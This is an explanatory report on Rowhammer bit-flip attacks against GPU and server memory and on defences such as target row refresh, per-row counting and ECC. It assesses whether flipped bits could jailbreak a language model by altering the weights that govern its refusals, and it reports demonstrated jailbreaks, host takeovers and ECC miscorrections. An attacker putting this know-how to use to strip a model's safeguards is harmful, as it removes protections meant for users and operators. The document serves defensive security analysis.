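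Confidential computing helps more directly by assigning whole GPUs to one customer, which keeps other customers' programs away from the weights. Before sending any secrets, that customer can also require proof that the hardware started in the expected state. This proof, called attestation, does not detect a weight that changes later. Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential computing on GPUBreach as unknown.

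### Which deployments are exposed

Most chatbot users can send only text, and none of these GPU attacks works through text alone. The risk depends mainly on who else can run code near the model:

| Where the model runs | Who could attempt Rowhammer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own GPUs, with no outside code | Only someone who has already broken in | No direct route for an outsider |
| A time-shared workstation GPU | Another customer | Jailbreak demonstrated with ECC off |
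| A GPU split with MIG | Another customer, but in separate memory | Untested |
| A one-customer GPU that also runs untrusted code | Whoever wrote that code | Takeover demonstrated, but not a jailbreak |
| The processor of a shared server | Another customer | Main memory flips more easily, but no jailbreak demonstrated |
| A personal computer | Any malicious program on it | Similar to a one-customer GPU |

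The risk also depends on the type of GPU. Lin and colleagues found bit flips on four workstation GPU models but none on the other GPUs they tested, including one with the kind of memory that most large data-centre GPUs use. The biggest AI services run on such GPUs and can keep outside code off them, so they are much less exposed than a small company that rents part of a workstation GPU.

Cloud companies do not seem to regard the danger as urgent. Google paid a $600 reward for the report on GPUBreach, but sometimes pays $43,000 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*. Some customers also cannot turn on ECC, as is usually advised. The company that rented out three of the four vulnerable GPU models for the *GPUThor* tests did not let its customers do so.

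## Row refresh and error-correcting memory

If an attacker gets a program onto the same GPU as the model, the remaining defences are in the memory itself. Memory chips can refresh threatened rows before their bits flip. Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs flipped bits when the GPU reads the data. Both protect all data alike, whether the attacker wants to wreck the model or remove its refusals.

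### Target row refresh

Memory chips refresh every row regularly (once every 32 milliseconds in DDR5, the current generation of memory for ordinary processors), but this is too slow to prevent Rowhammer errors. Manufacturers have therefore added target row refresh (TRR) since DDR4, the previous generation. The chip looks for rows that programs access unusually often and uses part of its regular refresh time to recharge the rows beside them. The A6000's GDDR6 memory also has a form of TRR.

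The hard part is keeping count. According to Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, an attacker can make up to 620,000 row accesses in one bank of DDR5 memory within a single refresh period. If T accesses to a row are enough to flip bits beside it, the number of rows that can reach T in that time is

620,000 / T

Recent measurements of DDR5 put T between 5,000 and 12,000. At 5,000, a reliable tracker would have to follow 124 rows in every bank. In practice it needs to follow more, because a tracker that clears its counts at intervals can miss accesses split across two consecutive intervals, so it has to act at half of T to be safe. For a T of 3,000, Taneja and Qureshi calculate that each bank needs 416 counters, and the hardware would have to search all of them at every access.

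Trackers that large take up too much space and power, so manufacturers have used smaller ones. An attacker can overload a small tracker by also accessing many other rows, until it loses count of the row doing the damage. The TRRespass attack did this to DDR4 memory in 2020. Manufacturers also keep their designs secret, which makes it hard for customers to check them. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that secrecy gives limited protection, because an analyst who works out how a chip's TRR operates can then find accesses that get past it.

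TRR has improved. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found considerably fewer blind spots in DDR5 chips than in DDR4. But they used the ones they did find to gain administrator rights on an ordinary desktop computer with SK Hynix DDR5 memory.

### Refresh management and per-row counting

Newer schemes divide the work between the memory chip and the memory controller, the circuit that sends the chip commands. In refresh management, the controller regularly pauses normal traffic to give the chip extra time for protective refreshes. The chip still has to identify which rows need them, so a poor tracker remains a weakness.

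Per-row activation counting (PRAC) removes the need for a tracker by giving every row its own counter, stored in extra cells in the same row. Each access adds one to the count. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the controller, which can carry on for 180 nanoseconds before it has to stop and let the chip refresh the threatened rows. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) notes that these pauses happen only after an alert, not at regular intervals.

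The counters slow every row access, even when nobody is attacking, because the chip has to read, increase and rewrite a counter each time it closes a row. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4%.

PRAC's security also depends on details that the standard leaves to manufacturers. Several rows can reach the limit at about the same time, so the chip may need a queue. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) reports that a simple first-come, first-served queue is vulnerable to targeted attacks, and that the pauses can leak information about what other programs are doing. *QPRAC* (2025) proposes a queue that serves the busiest rows first. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), designs of this kind would protect even memory in which fewer than 100 accesses could flip a bit.

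Microsoft has put a different defence into the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server processor. It normally counts accesses with a small tracker. If too many busy rows overload the tracker, the controller switches to chance: at each access, it refreshes the neighbouring rows with probability p. With p = 1/150, the probability that a row receives 3,000 accesses without setting off a single refresh is

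(1 − 1/150)^3000 ≈ 2 in a billion

Random refreshing needs no counters, but it costs time whenever it is on, so the controller uses it only when the tracker is overloaded.

Taneja and Qureshi found a gap in the switch from random refreshing back to counting. A row can leave the random phase with hundreds of accesses that the newly cleared tracker has not counted. They calculate that an attacker could exploit this to cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years for random refreshing alone. Microsoft has not published its settings, so Taneja and Qureshi used estimates, and they did not attack a real Cobalt processor.

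| Scheme | How it finds threatened rows | Standard | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target row refresh | A small tracker in the chip | No common design | Widespread in DDR4 and DDR5, and present in GDDR6 |
| Refresh management | A tracker in the chip, with extra time from the controller | DDR5 and HBM3 | Some GPUs with GDDR6X memory |
| Per-row activation counting | A counter for every row | Optional in DDR5 since 2024 | None confirmed |
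| Microsoft's controller defence | A small tracker, then chance | None | Azure Cobalt 200 |

Google says that current DDR5 systems lack PRAC but that future versions of DDR5 and of LPDDR6, a type for mobile devices, will support it. Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud companies have begun to reuse memory modules from retired servers, so today's vulnerable DDR5 could stay in service for more than a decade. Owners of the GPUs on which researchers have demonstrated Rowhammer can't add any of the newer schemes, which leaves them with ECC.

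### How ECC handles one, two and three errors

ECC memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. A small version with four data bits and four check bits shows how this works.

The first seven bits are numbered 1 to 7. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, which the hardware sets so that XORing the positions of all the 1s gives zero. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, so 3 XOR 6 (011 and 110 in binary) is 101, which is 5. The eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even.

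When the hardware reads the block, it repeats both calculations. If some of the first seven bits have flipped, the XOR is no longer zero in most cases. It equals the XOR of the flipped positions:

| Flipped bits | XOR of positions | Number of 1s | What the hardware does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | Correct data |
| 3 and 6 | 5 | Even | Reports an error it cannot correct | Wrong data, but reported |
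| 1, 3 and 7 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 | Four wrong bits and no warning |

The XOR is 5 every time. An even number of 1s distinguishes the double error from the single one, but the triple error looks the same as a single error in bit 5. The hardware therefore flips bit 5, which was correct. This miscorrection is a form of silent corruption, because it is logged as a routine repair.

NVIDIA does not publish its ECC design, but Lin and colleagues inferred in their *GPUThor* experiments that eight check bits protect each 16 bytes of data. A standard code would need nine to catch every double error in that much data, so NVIDIA's design probably differs in some detail. It still behaved like the miniature version, correcting single errors and reporting double ones. After a triple error, it flipped a fourth bit and recorded a successful correction.

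### What ECC costs, and why it was enough at first

*GPUHammer* produced eight bit flips in four banks of an A6000's memory. Single flips cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. ECC was off in these experiments, as it is by default on that card. *GPUHammer* did not test the attack with ECC on, but each flip was in a different row, so ECC would have corrected them all.

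In tests, turning on ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. This overhead is small compared with that of many software defences, but an operator whose model barely fits on the card may still be reluctant to give up 3 gigabytes.

In 2026, two independent teams used GPU bit flips to take over the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which need the IOMMU to be off. Like GPUBreach, both produced too few flips to get past ECC:

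| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host and, in later tests, got past ECC |

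ECC fails only when at least two flips land in the same block. If n flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / (2W)

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes. With 16 flips, the expected number of double errors is about 0.000002. But this number grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that makes 7,000 times as many flips causes about 50 million times as many double errors.

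### GPUThor

GPUThor reached such numbers. Earlier attacks on GPUs spent most of their accesses on overloading the TRR tracker. Lin and colleagues found a way to access the rows that cause the damage up to 6.6 times as often while still getting past TRR. They tested four workstation GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, hammering four banks of each with ECC off. The column of expected double errors comes from the formula:

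| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Double errors expected by chance | Double errors found | Triple errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The double errors are only slightly more common than expected by chance from the number of flips, so a defence that cut the flips to a tenth would cut the double errors to about a hundredth.

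The 387 double and 2 triple errors in this table occurred with ECC off and show what ECC would have had to handle, though some reports, such as The Next Web's, say it was on. Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. On four of its banks, ECC corrected nearly all the errors. The exceptions were 94 double errors, which it reported, and one triple error, which it miscorrected. With ECC off, four banks produced about 57,000 flips.

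### Which attacks worked with ECC on

The simplest attack is to crash the GPU. On these cards, a reported error stops every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one error an hour on the A6000, and they estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes. A cloud server takes roughly 20 minutes to recover, so hourly crashes would put it out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces each damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 had used all the spares in one bank and marked itself as defective.

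More seriously, Lin and colleagues took over the host computer in two ways on the A6000. The single silent error was enough to gain administrator rights even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU did not report the error and so did not stop the attacker's program. The second attack used double errors, which the GPU reports but takes up to 10 milliseconds to act on. The program can use the corrupted data until the GPU stops it, and that was enough time to take over a host whose IOMMU was off.

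| Attack | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecking a model's accuracy | Shown on an A6000 | Not shown |
| Bit-flip jailbreak | Shown on an A6000 | Not shown |
| Crashing the GPU | Not needed, since ECC itself triggers the crash | Shown on an A6000 |
| Taking over the host | Shown on all four cards | Shown on an A6000 |

The Next Web reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on, but the experiments support this only for the A6000. The other three probably have the same weakness, especially the A5000, which produced more than three times as many flips per gigabyte.

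ECC still made the takeover much slower. GPUThor needed about a minute on the A6000 without ECC, but four days of preparation with it, though the final step still took less than two minutes. An attacker who rents a GPU for an afternoon would probably fail, while one with a long-term contract might succeed. Lin and colleagues planned to publish their code in November 2026, which would reduce the skill needed for an attack but not the preparation time.

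### Could silent errors jailbreak a model?

The jailbreaks that Coalson and colleagues simulated required flipping 5 to 25 specific bits. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues found a single silent error in four banks, and hammering one bank took about a day per test data pattern. If all 384 banks on the A6000 behaved like those four, the card would have around a hundred places where a silent error could occur, and finding them all would take more than a year. But this estimate is based on one error and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

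Silent errors are also hard for an attacker to control. In the case that Lin and colleagues observed, the error changed four bits within one 16-byte block, which holds eight float16 weights. The attacker cannot choose which four, because the weak cells determine three of them and the ECC design determines the fourth. To jailbreak the model, the attacker would have to find blocks where this combination of flips weakens refusals without harming ordinary answers. A large model has hundreds of millions of blocks, so suitable ones may well exist, but no one has published a search for them.

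An attack may not need silent errors to be common. With swapping, an attacker might be able to make every change using one memory location that reliably produces them, just as the jailbreak on a real A6000 made all its changes using two weak cells. Operators who rely on ECC therefore have another reason to restrict swapping.

What protects the model best is probably the crash. After a reported error, the operator has to reset the GPU and reload the model, which erases all the earlier flips. Of the 95 errors that ECC failed to correct on the A6000, 94 were of this kind. If an attacker caused such errors blindly, the chance that five in a row would be silent is

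(1/95)^5 ≈ 1 in 8 billion

An attacker who had mapped the memory beforehand would do much better, but would still risk losing all progress with each mistake. Repeated crashes are a serious problem for someone trying to jailbreak a model unnoticed.

The takeover is stronger evidence against relying on ECC than the rate of silent errors in weights, because an attacker who controls the GPU's memory doesn't have to change weights one flip at a time.

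### Using corrected errors as an alarm

With ECC, the GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and an attack produces far more of them than normal wear. An operator who checks the counter every few minutes could notice the attacker's preparations days before the attack succeeds and remove the program responsible. Crashes and replaced memory rows are other warning signs.

Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator should watch for the first sudden increase and not rely on the total. The GPU also doesn't replace a row after a silent error. Any program on the GPU can read the counter, which helps an attacker find weak cells. If NVIDIA restricted access to administrators, operators could still use the counter as a warning and attackers would lose one source of information, although Lin and colleagues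 could also detect corrections from small delays in their own programs.

A software checksum would complement ECC here, since it would catch the four wrong bits left by a miscorrection.

### Server GPUs

Most large AI services use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Recent versions have on-die error-correcting code (ECC), which corrects errors inside the chip before the data leave it. According to *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA's A100, H100 and B100 all have it, as does the newer GDDR7 memory in the RTX 5090 graphics card. TechSpot reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically.

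No published experiment has flipped bits in the memory of an A100 or its successors. *GPUHammer* tested an A100 and found no flips. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. The A100's cells may be harder to flip or its TRR may be better, or the attack may have caused single-bit flips that on-die ECC corrected and hid. A stronger attack would show which explanation is right, as GPUThor did for the A6000.

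When the A100 and later server GPUs report an error, they can also usually stop only the program that ran into it, so one customer can no longer crash another's model. But a model that keeps running also keeps any flips it already has, so this removes some of the incidental protection that crashes give. Lin and colleagues argue that a silent triple error could still lead to a takeover on these GPUs, because the GPUs' ECC has the same basic limit. The inference is reasonable, but they have not produced such an error on one of these GPUs.

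They suggest stronger codes that can correct several errors per block, such as Chipkill, which some servers use to keep working when a whole memory chip fails. These codes would need more storage and bandwidth, on top of ECC's existing overhead.

### What NVIDIA advises

NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* in a notice of 9 July 2025, pointing out that the tested A6000 had ECC off. IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a post on the Israeli university network's mailing list, quotes the notice. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. AMD gave owners of its GDDR6 cards similar advice in its response to *GPUHammer*. The advice was sound at the time, since ECC would have stopped every GPU attack then known.

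A second notice, on 21 August 2026, responded to GPUThor. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA still wants customers to turn ECC on, but no longer treats it as enough by itself. It recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU and watching for corrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. For systems that need more assurance, it recommends data-centre GPUs. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

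NVIDIA's combination would not have stopped the takeover that used the silent error. Since the IOMMU can't protect weights in GPU memory either, an operator worried about jailbreaks should focus more on the advice about monitoring and about who shares the GPU.

### ECC in processor memory

GPUs are repeating what happened earlier with processors. In Intel's *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* (2026), Cojocar and Leong list attacks that got past ECC in two successive generations of memory, ECCploit in DDR3 and ECC.fail in DDR4. Cojocar led the research on ECCploit. DDR5 chips have on-die ECC as standard, but the Phoenix team reported in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) that it does not stop Rowhammer either.

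None of these attacks targeted a language model. They matter most to operators who run models on a CPU or keep a copy of the weights in main memory for reloading. Servers normally have ECC enabled for main memory, while many personal computers have only on-die ECC.

Cojocar and Leong see ECC as one useful layer of defence among several, designed for random faults and not for an attacker who chooses the errors. Intel has developed a version of ECC that scrambles the data with a secret key before storing them, so an attacker can't predict which combination of flips will get past the check. Google is less optimistic about scrambling alone and sees no valuable protection in memory encryption unless the hardware also checks the data cryptographically. Google is judging Rowhammer attacks in general, though, and a jailbreak would still be harder if the attacker couldn't predict the damage.
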